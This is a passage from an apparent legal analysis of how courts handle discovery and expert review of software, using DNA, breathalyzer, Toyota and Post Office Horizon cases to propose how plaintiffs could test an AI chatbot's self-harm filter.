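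The court's other example, coding errors in STRmix, was less convincing because the court acknowledged that testing had exposed them before anyone found them by reading the code. STRmix (2021) complained that some of the briefs in *Pickett* had misdescribed its software. In a later case, New Jersey prosecutors accused one of the experts behind those briefs of mischaracterising the evidence.

Within two weeks, Pickett's prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). The company has since become more open. It now says it gives legal teams a working copy of TrueAllele and confidential access to its code, subject to its own policies.

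A slide presentation by Cybergenetics (2022) compares nine match statistics that different programs and versions produced for the DNA in the case of Chubbs, who pleaded no contest in 2016. They range from ten thousand to more than a quintillion. Results from two versions of the program LikeLTD differ by a factor of more than 1,600. An expert who tests the wrong version of an AI safeguard could likewise get a misleading result.

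One reason for opening TrueAllele's code is that nobody can check a likelihood ratio against a true value, the way they can check a breathalyzer against a blood sample. This reason applies less to safeguards, because people can read a conversation and judge whether a filter should have stopped it. In a talk on trade secrets, Cybergenetics argues that developers establish a program's reliability by running it on data, and that its source code is irrelevant. The first claim is largely right for safeguards, which is a good reason to let the other side's expert run the tests.

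### How often courts refuse, and a proposed test

Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's source code. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21. The legal standard made little difference, as 12 of 13 courts refused under *Frye* and three of four under *Daubert*. The three successful requests, including Pickett's, were among the more recent, and in each the defence could cite errors that reviewers had found in comparable software. A plaintiff who knows little about one company's filter might likewise cite a documented failure in another's.

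These figures probably overstate the difficulty for someone like Adam Raine's parents. All 24 were criminal cases, where discovery is usually narrower, and the secrets belonged to an outside company. Civil judges often require a party to disclose source code under a protective order.

For their wider study, the researchers started with cases they knew, a casebook and news reports, then followed citations and searched with AI research tools. This was a sensible way to find disputes that are hard to locate in court files, but it can't be used to estimate how often companies succeed in withholding evidence.

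The paper lists seven things that a developer has and a challenger usually lacks: the model, the data behind it, internal documents, logs of real use, expertise, computing power, and the infrastructure for running tests. The last three get less attention, but a copy of a large model is useless to an expert who can't afford to run it. One of these does not always help without the others. In Houston, teachers sued over software that scored their performance, and their expert saw part of its code. He still could not reproduce a score, because each score depended on data about other teachers and their students.

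One kind of access can often replace another. A developer that won't release its training data might instead provide test results and enough computing power for an expert to run new tests. Cen and colleagues base a three-part test for judges on this idea.

Suppose a teenager has been injured after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. His parents have the transcript, and the company says that its self-harm filter worked. At the first step, the judge would deny the parents' request for more access if they could already prove their claim, or if they couldn't prove it even with everything the company has. Their request would pass this step because the transcript shows what the chatbot wrote but not how the filter scored it.

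The judge would next work out the least access that would let the parents reproduce the elements of their claim. For a design defect, this might be the chance to run the boy's messages through the old model and filter at several settings. The judge then compares that baseline with what the parents have requested:

> benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access

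The benefit is what it would cost the parents to get equivalent access on their own. The risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, the baseline is worth $2 million to the parents and carries a risk of $200,000, a benefit-to-risk ratio of 10. A sample of other users' conversations, worth $3 million with a risk of $250,000, has a ratio of 12 and passes. The parents might also want the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. If the weights would cost $100 million to recreate, and the company faces a 2% chance of a leak that would cost it $5 billion, the ratio is 1 and the request fails.

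Finally, the company may offer a substitute, as long as it is just as useful for proving the claim and its ratio is no worse. For example, the company could run the expert's tests on its own servers. It could also keep its secret and accept an adverse inference, which lets the jury assume the missing evidence would have hurt the company.

The division in the middle is less exact than it looks. The company will supply most of the figures for risk and has a strong incentive to make them large. Measuring benefit by replacement cost is also odd, because it makes the weights look enormously valuable even if they would reveal little about a separate filter. The researchers answer that nobody can know beforehand how much a piece of evidence will help, and that the last step corrects for overestimates. But that step works only if the company proposes more limited access. Still, the questions are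 good, and a judge could use them now because they come from existing rules on relevance and proportionality.

### What developers object to

Trade secrecy is the most familiar objection to giving access. Perlin said Cybergenetics had spent millions of dollars over 20 years on TrueAllele and that rivals could copy it from the code. Courts usually respond with a protective order, but its terms can restrict the review. Cybergenetics wanted Pickett's expert to read 170,000 lines of code under supervision and take notes only by hand. Perlin estimated that reading the whole program would take eight and a half years. The company also wanted $1 million in automatic liability for any breach. The New Jersey court noted that a model order for patent cases in northern California has no such penalty and lets experts print parts of the code.

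Even a fair protective order prevents other specialists from checking the expert's work. These orders also commonly exclude anyone with an interest in a competing product, which in AI could rule out many of the people who understand the system best.

A second objection is that disclosure may help people defeat the safeguard. If users learned that a filter acts only on scores above 0.9, some would reword their messages to score just below that. The danger is greater for a filter against weapons advice than for one that a company has already retired, though an old weakness may survive in a new version. A court can require the expert to work in a secure room or on a computer that the company controls, and can keep the exact prompts out of public filings. But to measure a miss rate there, the expert needs a working copy of the system and enough computing power for thousands of tests, not just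 documents. The expert's results also need protection from the company's staff. Lawyers for newspapers suing OpenAI had spent more than 150 hours searching training data on machines that OpenAI provided when, in November 2024, much of their work disappeared. They said OpenAI's engineers had erased it, while OpenAI blamed the way the lawyers' team had used the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure or file names.

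Developers also object to the cost. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by authors, the court ordered Meta to hand over the data it had used in safety training on intellectual property. The order is a useful precedent for safeguard cases because models learn what to refuse from such data. The court refused to make Meta hand over the much larger raw dataset, relying on Meta's own technical paper for its size.

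Query access lets an expert send prompts and record the answers. It costs the company much less than access to internal data and reveals few secrets. It is the best way to test how a system responds to a given request, but it can't show how often real users make such requests, and the expert may be unable to tell whether the model or a filter blocked an answer. To answer those questions, the expert needs internal scores and logs, and sharing the logs raises privacy objections.

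### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations followed. They wanted records of users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI holds tens of billions of these logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). When the publishers asked for a sample of 20 million, OpenAI offered instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved their work.

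Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that offer, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that the limit of 20 million chat logs, the removal of identifying details, and the existing protective order protected users' privacy.

The same reasoning would help a plaintiff who wants to test a safeguard. A company that selects the relevant conversations also decides what counts as a failure. Without the conversations it leaves out, nobody can calculate how often the safeguard fails.

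But this sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and the accounts of large business customers, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. A teenager who wants to hide a conversation may well delete it, which would keep it out of the sample. Removing users' identities may also make it impossible to link one person's conversations over several weeks or to learn that the person was a child.

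Even a random sample of 20 million logs may be too small to catch a rare failure. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a million will appear in the sample about 20 times. If it occurs in one in 100 million, the sample has an 82% chance of containing no examples, although the full set of logs would contain hundreds.

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An expert could compare these with later logs to estimate how much the filter helped. The expert would have to account for changes in OpenAI's models and in how people used them over the same period.

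The publishers now say the evidence is incomplete. They ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs because it allegedly broke court orders and failed to preserve other logs (The New York Times, *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026*, 2026). They also accuse OpenAI of hiding, for two years, tools that could search its training data and ChatGPT's output (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports the publishers' claim that an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicts the company's earlier statements. These are one side's allegations, but they suggest that a plaintiff should ask early what a company can search and get the answer under oath.

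### Evidence that disappears

Logs were being deleted while the case was under way. The publishers say they learned in November 2024 that OpenAI had not been preserving output logs since they sued. Six months later, in May 2025, Judge Wang ordered the company to keep logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that the order broke its commitments to users because it covered chats they had chosen to erase. The parties later agreed to end the general obligation as of 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

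In an injury case the court can avoid most of this conflict, because it can begin with one user's account. Preserving the system is harder, because what a user experiences as one chatbot combines model weights, hidden instructions that the developer adds to each conversation, filters, thresholds, and settings such as how randomly the model chooses words. The chatbot may also draw on memories of earlier chats. A company can change any of these separately, and can give two users different versions on the same day. The company therefore needs to keep the software that runs the model and a record of which settings applied to the user, as well as the weights.

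Because of the randomness, the expert would also have to run each conversation many times and report how often the safeguard intervened.

A plaintiff's lawyer should ask for all of this in writing before filing suit. Under the federal rules, a party that should expect litigation must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic evidence. If it fails to and the lost evidence cannot be replaced, the judge may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But the judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. A company that retires a model on its normal schedule may not have meant to do this, so requesting the evidence early is much more useful than seeking a penalty later.

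### A request list for one injury case

Pickett's lawyers asked for the version of the software used in the case, the inputs and outputs of the validation studies, and records of errors. Their list is a good model, and the teenager's parents could adapt it as follows.

| Request | What the expert could find out | A narrower alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The boy's complete account record, including deleted chats, images, age information and settings | What he and the chatbot wrote, and what the company knew about him | None needed, since the data are his own |
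| The filter's score for each message, the threshold, and any action that followed | Whether the software missed the danger or detected it and did nothing | Disclosure only to lawyers and experts |
| The model, instructions and filters he used, in working order | Whether a stricter setting would have ended the conversation | The company runs the expert's tests under supervision |
| All tests of the self-harm safeguards, including failures and abandoned tests | What the company knew, and whether it had a basis for its public claims | Full results for the versions he used |
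| Change records and bug reports | Whether tests of another version apply to his | Only changes that affected self-harm safeguards |
| A random sample of other users' conversations, including some the filter did not flag | The miss rate and the false alarm rate | Independent reviewers label the sample on the company's servers |
| Documents on how the company chose the threshold | Which harms and costs it weighed | Final decisions and the data behind them |
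| Deletion schedules and a list of search tools | What is missing, and what the company can still find | Sworn testimony from an engineer |

Some of these records may not exist. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged a program that set their care budgets. They asked for its accuracy tests, but the state had never done any. If a company in a safeguard case also had no tests to produce, that could be valuable evidence that it had no basis for its claims.

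The parents can request evidence in stages. They should immediately demand that the developer preserve everything on the list, then seek the boy's own record and filter scores, which raise few privacy or cost concerns. Suppose the scores show that the filter rated his last messages at 0.85 and acted only above 0.9. Their expert could then explain to the judge specifically, as Chubbs's expert never did, why she needs to run the old version at 0.8 and why she needs other users' conversations to count the false alarms that setting would have caused.

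## Examining the software

An expert with access to a developer's software can check whether it does what the developer's documents describe it as meant to do. In static analysis, the expert reads the source code, usually with a program that flags suspicious lines. In dynamic analysis, the expert runs the software and observes it. Black-box testing is narrower, because the tester feeds known inputs into the finished product without looking inside it.

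Courts have hardly begun to examine the software behind AI safeguards, but they have spent years examining breathalyzer software in drunk-driving cases. A breathalyzer works a little like an AI filter, in that it turns a measurement into a number that is compared with a legal limit. Drivers in several states argued that errors in the code made the number unreliable.

### New Jersey

In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breathalyzer made by Draeger. The state claimed that the machine was reliable enough to convict a driver on its reading alone. The machine measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell in which alcohol produces an electric current.

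Draeger refused to disclose the code. The New Jersey Supreme Court appointed a retired judge as special master, and he held four months of hearings without it. He had to rely on black-box tests, in which the machine correctly measured samples of known strength, and he found it generally reliable. The court saw "considerable force" in the argument that such tests are enough. But the drivers' constitutional rights were at stake, and after Draeger joined the case, the court sent it back for a code review. The two sides could not agree on a neutral reviewer, so each hired its own software firm, and the firms reached different conclusions.

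Draeger's own expert found the most serious bug. If the results from a driver's first two breaths were too far apart, the machine tested a third breath, which brought the number of readings to six. The program had room for only four when it calculated the final result, so it could leave out the lowest reading and report too high an alcohol level. The machine still printed all six readings correctly, so the state could recalculate the old results. Draeger had also disabled a routine that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. Most of the experts thought that without it the machine would freeze rather than print a wrong figure. The drivers' expert alleged thousands of other programming errors, but the court dismissed these as matters of style or theory because nothing linked them to a wrong result.

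Both firms missed a formula that compensates for ageing fuel cells. When it applies, it raises the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between that reading and the infrared one. The court learned of it from Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible for the code, near the end of his testimony. The judges accepted the formula as sound, although it undercut Draeger's marketing claim that the two measurements were independent. The firms' oversight did not trouble them, because the machine had passed its black-box tests. Still, the oversight is a good reason to question programmers under oath as well as read their code.

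Another problem came from the state's instructions, which the software followed exactly. After an earlier court misstated the permitted difference between breath readings, the state told Draeger to double it, and third tests almost disappeared. The Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors rely on two-breath results outside the old limit.

The court admitted the other results under the general-acceptance test, with conditions. The state had to recalculate every three-breath result, correct the software, recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year, and give defendants twelve documents about the machine's condition. Only Draeger could change the code, the state had to give the public detailed notice of any changes, and each printed report had to show the software version. In 2013 the court rejected a claim that the state had not complied with its order (Insurance Journal,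 *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest*, 2013).

None of this protected the results from a calibration failure, which reading the code could not have revealed. According to New Jersey Courts, the 2008 ruling covered machines calibrated under a protocol that state scientist Thomas Brettell developed in 2004. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the same court held that results were unreliable if the person calibrating the machine had not used a thermometer traceable to national standards. Prosecutors had accused a police sergeant of skipping that step, which put more than 20,000 tests in doubt.

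### Minnesota

Minnesota drivers requested the source code of another breathalyzer, CMI's Intoxilyzer 5000EN. In 2007 the Minnesota Supreme Court let stand an order to disclose it, and judges later granted the same request in more than 4,200 cases. The court then assigned the challenges to one trial judge, who heard the experts in December 2010. The court's *In Re: Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012) describes what each expert had done.

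Timothy Black, a systems consultant, travelled to Kentucky to see the code, which runs to more than 1,100 printed pages. He spent six and a half hours on it, including time spent reviewing his notes and planning. He then built his own equipment and concluded that mobile phones could distort the results without the software detecting it. The judge found his experiments badly documented and compared his video of them to a home movie. Karl Schubert had read the code line by line as part of a team at Computer Forensic Services. The drivers had hired the firm, but its report concluded that the machine gave valid measurements and worked as designed. The judge wrote that the report cast "a large shadow over the hearing".

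The experts did establish one serious defect. The machine normally needed at least 1.1 litres of air, but one version of the software raised this to about 1.8 litres for people who blew very hard. The machine could therefore report a "deficient sample" from a driver who had given enough breath. Minnesota law treats failure to give two adequate samples as a refusal to take the test, and a driver who refuses can lose his or her licence for at least a year.

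The trial judge ruled on the two kinds of result separately, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld him in 2012. The defects did not affect numerical readings, so prosecutors could use them. But prosecutors could use a "deficient sample" report from that software version only with other evidence that the software had not caused it, such as an officer's observations of the driver. It is sensible to treat an AI filter's results separately too, because its high scores might nearly always identify real danger while its low scores mean very little. An expert would have to validate each kind of score.

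The court also barred drivers from presenting the rejected criticisms of the code at their own trials. Three justices dissented, arguing that a lawyer who asks whether an officer kept phones away from the machine also needs to explain why that matters. The majority replied that experts could still testify about interference from phones, but not about the code's failure to detect it.

### Massachusetts

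An expert in Massachusetts ran an automated scan of the Alcotest 7110's code and counted more than 7,000 errors and 3,000 warnings. But after a hearing, a judge found only minor flaws, which had about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a falsely high result. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Kirk P. Camblin* (2017) upheld his decision to admit the breath test results. By then the defendant was mainly arguing instead that the machine could mistake other chemicals for alcohol.

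Meanwhile, hundreds of Massachusetts drivers had challenged a newer model, the Alcotest 9510. A judge on the state's highest court let their experts run the machine as well as read its code. The District Court decided *Commonwealth v. Ananias* (2017) after ten days of testimony. The drivers' code expert, Evan Kovanis, and the state's, Andrew McKenna, noticed many of the same oddities. Both worried about a line of code indicating that the machine had no fuel-cell sensor. A Draeger programmer then explained that each state loads its own configuration file, and that the Massachusetts file turned the sensor on. Kovanis also wrongly reported that some variables had no starting value, when the code had set one a few lines earlier. The defence used public money to hire an expert in dynamic analysis but never called him to testify.

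The drivers found more damaging evidence in a database of 93,000 test results. The machine was supposed to reject a test if its two sensors differed by more than 38 micrograms per litre, but it had reported fifteen tests that exceeded this limit. The state recalled its roughly 350 machines. When Draeger's witness testified, inspectors had checked ninety and none had the correct limit. Some limits were too strict and others too lax, which Draeger attributed to human error. The judge called this "mystifying and disturbing" but decided that it did not make the machine scientifically unreliable, because the wrong limit did not change the alcohol reading itself. Draeger set the limit separately on each machine, so a machine could have the wrong limit even if its code was correct.

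He also relied on Edward Conde, a government engineer who had run eight kinds of test on the 9510. But Conde had tested a generic machine without the Massachusetts software. An AI developer does something similar if it tests a bare model and cites the results as evidence about a chatbot with different instructions and filters.

The judge accepted that the 9510 could produce reliable results, but he excluded results from machines that the state police's Office of Alcohol Testing had calibrated before mid-September 2014, unless prosecutors could show that a particular machine had been calibrated properly. Until then, the office had no written procedure, and its staff passed on the method by word of mouth.

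That ruling rested on incomplete evidence. The judge had ordered the office to produce all its calibration worksheets, and it had handed over 1,976, of which eleven recorded a failure. In August 2017 it emerged that the office had withheld others, eventually counted at 432, all recording failures. Adding them raises the share of worksheets with a failure from about 0.6% to 18%. The head of the office told investigators that failed attempts were irrelevant, because drivers were tested only on machines that had passed. A developer might say the same about tests of a safeguard it later improved, but failures show how often the process goes wrong and how much work it took to get a pass.

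In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court excluded breath tests taken on the 9510 from June 2011 to April 2019. About 27,000 people may now try to withdraw a guilty plea or get a new trial without proving misconduct in their own case. *Breath Test Litigation Update* (Silvia, 2023), written by one of the state's lead lawyers in the litigation, explains that those who pleaded guilty must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so had they known of the misconduct.

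Bad calibration and hidden records therefore damaged the prosecutions far more than bad code did. Judges could excuse untidy code in a breathalyzer because anyone can check the machine against a sample of known strength, and laboratories in several countries had done so. They should not excuse it in a safeguard whose developer has no comparable tests.

### Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when, she said, it sped up and would not stop. She pulled the parking brake and left a long skid mark, but the car hit an embankment. She was badly injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota blamed driver error and said that fail-safes in the throttle system would have caught a fault. In 2011, NASA engineers found no electronic cause of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, but they did not rule one out.

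The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had spent many months studying Toyota's code in a secure room. He testified that a small corruption of the computer's memory could stop one of the program's tasks. This task helped control the throttle and also ran several of the fail-safes, so a single fault could leave the throttle open and disable the protection against it. The plaintiffs' team deliberately stopped the task in a test car. Barr said the remaining fail-safes might not activate while the driver's foot stayed on the brake. Toyota answered that nobody had shown this happening on the road, let alone in Bookout's car. Barr said this was because the fault would leave no trace once the engine was switched off.

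In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Because juries don't give reasons, the verdict does not show how much of Barr's theory the jurors accepted. No appeals court reviewed the verdict.

That same month, James Selna, a federal judge in California, considered the legal problem in more detail in the case of Ida St. John, whose Camry had crashed in Georgia. Toyota argued that her experts could not identify the precise software fault or point to physical evidence that it had occurred. Selna admitted Barr's central opinions and refused to end the case. Georgia law did not require St. John to name the exact defect, and a jury could combine Barr's account of how the software might fail with evidence about the car and how she had driven it.

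Unlike the expert in New Jersey, who counted programming errors, Barr described a chain of events from a defect to the type of failure the driver reported, and the plaintiffs could test part of it. That may be enough when the fault leaves no evidence. An expert on a chatbot will usually have less excuse for a gap in the chain, because the developer may have a transcript, the filter's scores and a record of which software was running. If the developer has deleted these records, a judge should hesitate to hold the gap against the injured person.

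### The Post Office's Horizon system

Britain's Post Office used a computer system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, to keep its branches' accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters. It maintained that Horizon was robust. In a group action by 555 claimants, a court had to decide whether the system was robust and whether bugs could cause false shortfalls, as the *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment* explains.

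Much of the important evidence came from Fujitsu's error records. Support staff opened a ticket, called a Peak, for each problem and kept a Known Error Log of problems that might recur. The log turned out to be essential, although the Post Office had resisted disclosing it and its lawyers had called it a red herring.

The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, searched these records for bugs and traced their effects on branch accounts. Robert Worden, for the Post Office, focused more on the system's design and the safeguards meant to catch errors. He combined random samples of the records with targeted searches, then estimated how much money bugs could have cost the claimants. He calculated that it would take about 40,000 significant bugs to explain the claimants' disputed shortfalls of £18.7 million. The experts' combined list contained at most 29 bugs, of which he accepted 12. The Post Office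 added that Horizon had handled some 48 billion transactions over 20 years.

The judge, Peter Fraser, rejected Worden's calculation. Its weakness was that it applied averages from across the network to people who were in court because their accounts had gone wrong. One bug could also do a lot of damage. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. When the screen did not move on, she pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu discovered that the same fault had affected dozens of branches over about five years.

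The High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) found that bugs in the Horizon software had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, and that Fujitsu's staff had been able to change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The judge accepted that the latest version of Horizon was "relatively robust" but not that the earlier ones had been. The Post Office's *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), written from a draft of the ruling, called this the one positive finding and said that the Post Office had otherwise "lost on virtually every point".

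The Post Office had agreed to pay the claimants £57.75 million a few days before the judgment. Courts later overturned dozens of convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more. In *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), who represented the claimants, stress that a party needs a realistic case supported by careful evidence. The same advice would apply to a developer that calls its safeguards robust, because "robust" could mean that a system never fails, that it recovers from failures, or only that most users never notice one. Good results for the latest version of the software also did not show that earlier versions had worked properly for the people who used them.

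### England's presumption about computers

English law made Horizon harder to challenge. Under a 1984 statute, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. That presumption made some sense for clocks and traffic lights, which usually fail in obvious ways, but a large program can work for nearly everyone and still produce a plausible wrong figure for a few.

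A defendant can in theory rebut the presumption, but a subpostmaster needed evidence of bugs to do so, and that evidence was in records that Fujitsu held. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the rule in criminal cases. It suggested excluding routine material such as text messages, photographs and breathalyzer readings from the change, but the events in Massachusetts make that distinction look less safe. The consultation closed that April, so anyone relying on the presumption now would need to check whether the rule has changed.

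American courts have no equally general rule, but some statutes make it easier to admit evidence from particular machines. A Minnesota statute, for example, lets prosecutors use results from an approved breathalyzer without calling an expert to testify that the device is reliable. No comparable statute covers AI safeguards, so developers can't rely on such an exemption.

### What code review can show about an AI safeguard

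Much of a safeguard is ordinary software. Suppose the expert for the injured teenager's parents finds that the developer's program follows two rules:

> If the self-harm score is above 0.9, block the reply and show a crisis line. If the filter takes longer than 200 milliseconds to return a score, send the reply anyway.

She now knows the threshold and what happens when a message exceeds it. She also knows that the filter "fails open", meaning the conversation continues without protection if the filter breaks down. The developer may have had a good reason for this, such as keeping the service running when it is busy. But if the filter was ever too slow to check a reply, a claim that it checks every reply would be false. The logs should show how often that happened.

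The Massachusetts cases show why the expert should look beyond the main code. A configuration file, or an experiment the developer was running on some of its users, may have determined whether the filter was on for the boy that day and at what threshold. The expert should ask the engineers who maintain the system to confirm her reading of it. She can also break something on purpose, as Barr's side did, for example by disconnecting the filter in a test copy to see whether the chatbot keeps running.

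The score comes from a trained network with millions or billions of numerical weights, none of which a programmer chose. The code that runs the network mostly describes how to multiply and add those numbers, so an expert could read all of it without learning whether "I won't be around much longer" scores 0.2 or 0.95. Researchers have begun to work out what some parts of these networks do, but not well enough to predict every score by inspection. Inspection has the same limits for a refusal that a developer has trained into the model. To learn what scores the network gives or when the model refuses, the expert has to run them on many examples.

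A code review that finds no errors proves much less about a filter for suicidal language than about a breathalyzer. Alcohol absorbs infrared light in a known way, so a breathalyzer's code only has to apply the physics correctly. No such law exists for suicidal language, so a filter can run exactly as its programmers intended and still miss a teenager who uses slang.

Behavioural tests can also miss faults. The New Jersey bug affected a result only if the driver gave a third breath and one particular reading was the lowest of the six. A tester with ordinary samples might never have triggered it. Likewise, a thousand test conversations on a quiet server would not reveal that the filter stops working when the service is busy. If the expert reads the code first, she will know to test the system under heavy load and with scores just below the threshold.

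New Jersey requires every breath-test report to show the software version, and a similar requirement would suit an injunction over a chatbot. If the judge ordered the developer to log the model, filter and settings used for each reply, the next expert would at least know which system to examine.

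## What forensic science shows about validation

A laboratory can check a breathalyzer against a sample of known alcohol concentration. Examiners who compare hairs, bite marks, bullets and fingerprints could have tested themselves in much the same way, on samples whose source someone else knew, but for decades most did not. Courts let them testify anyway, because they had training and experience and because earlier courts had allowed it.

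DNA testing exposed errors in other forensic methods, but it was also unreliable at first. In the late 1980s its supporters called it infallible, although laboratories had no consistent way to decide whether two DNA patterns matched. After a New York judge refused to admit DNA evidence in 1989, scientists worked out reliable procedures. By 2016 the improved tests had cleared 342 convicted people. In many of those cases, a forensic expert had wrongly told the jury that a hair, a bullet or a bite mark pointed to the defendant.

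At Congress's request, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences examined the whole field of forensic science. In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), it concluded that prosecutors were introducing much forensic evidence “without any meaningful scientific validation”. President Obama then asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what else could be done. PCAST reviewed more than 2,000 papers for its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), and considered seven methods of linking a trace to its source. In Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* (2016), John Butler of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, put the central question as “Do you have data to support your claims?”, and too often there were no such data.

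### Two kinds of validity

PCAST first asked whether a method can work at all. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that an examiner who repeats it gets the same answer, that different examiners get the same answer, and that the answer is right often enough for the intended use. Researchers must have measured how often it is right, and more than one group must have tested the method under realistic conditions.

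Validity as applied concerns the case in court. The examiner must have shown in tests that he or she can use the method, must have used it properly in this case, and must not claim more than the studies of the method support. The samples in those studies must also resemble the one in the case. PCAST matched foundational validity to Rule 702's requirement of reliable methods, and validity as applied to its requirement that those methods be reliably applied.

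When a forensic method follows fixed steps, researchers can check each step. When it depends on human judgment, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) accepts only black-box studies as validation. In these studies, many examiners judge many samples whose true source the researchers know. An AI filter is automatic, but nobody can check the steps inside its network one by one, so a court should ask for black-box tests of the filter, as it would for an examiner.

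Suppose a developer tests its self-harm filter on ten thousand single messages written in English by adults, and the filter misses 2% of the dangerous ones. If other researchers get similar results, the filter has foundational validity for messages of that kind. But the test provides little evidence of how well the filter works for a teenager who writes in slang over several weeks, and none of whether it was running on the night he was hurt.

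### Hair

Hair examiners used a microscope to compare a hair from a crime scene with a suspect's hairs on more than 20 features. Hairs from one head differ, and hairs from two people can look alike. Nobody knew how many people shared a given set of features, so when an examiner testified that a hair could be the defendant's, the court couldn't tell whether ten people or ten million could have been its source.

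In 2012, after courts had exonerated three men whom FBI hair examiners had helped to convict, the FBI began to review old testimony. It agreed the criteria with the Justice Department, the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). Reviewers read trial transcripts and looked for three kinds of overstatement: implying that the hair could have come only from the defendant, attaching an unfounded probability to the match, and citing the thousands of hairs the examiner had analyzed as proof of his accuracy. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) gives the first results. Examiners had overstated the evidence in 257 (96%) of the 268 trials where they had testified against the defendant. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or in a report.

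Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* that the reviewers counted overstated testimony, not false matches. An examiner could exaggerate about a hair that really was the defendant's. Newspapers misread the result as showing that the FBI's hair matches were nearly always wrong. A 2002 FBI study gives better evidence on false matches. It used DNA to recheck 80 cases where examiners had found two hairs indistinguishable, and in nine of them, or 11%, the hairs came from different people. That share would rise if the police brought in more innocent suspects, so it is not a fixed property of the method.

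By 2018 the FBI review had found overstatements in 93% of the trial transcripts but in only half of the 1,729 laboratory reports it checked. Cole and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that examiners wanted to help win the trial, though they add that testimony is longer than a report and that the cases that went to trial may have differed from the rest. Whatever the reason, a judge in a safeguard case should compare what the company's witness claims in court with what its engineers wrote beforehand.

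Careful wording did not solve the problem. Cole and colleagues examined the cases of 125 people who were convicted partly on hair evidence and later exonerated. In those cases, 61% of the state and local examiners had stayed within the FBI's limits, using phrases such as “consistent with”. A sample of only wrongful convictions can't show how often such phrases mislead jurors. But a statement can be true and still give jurors almost no information, and this also applies to a company's statement that a chatbot is “designed to refuse” harmful requests.

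Experience was a poor substitute for data because the examiners seldom learned the right answer. Someone who has compared ten thousand hairs but never found out which matches were false does not know how often he is wrong. Similarly, an employee who has reviewed ten thousand flagged conversations does not know how often the filter fails, because she never saw the conversations it missed. PCAST adds that certification, written protocols and codes of ethics cannot replace measured accuracy. OpenAI's reply to Texas that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT also describes good practice rather than measured accuracy.

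### Bullet lead

From the 1960s, examiners used chemistry to link bullets to suspects when the police had no gun or the bullet was too damaged to show useful marks. An FBI chemist measured seven elements in the lead, including antimony, tin and arsenic. If a bullet fragment from the crime scene and a bullet from the suspect's home were indistinguishable on all seven, the examiner testified that they probably came from the same source.

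The FBI asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to check this. The council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) found that the FBI was using the best instruments available and measuring suitable elements. It recommended better statistics and quality control, but the chemistry was sound on the whole.

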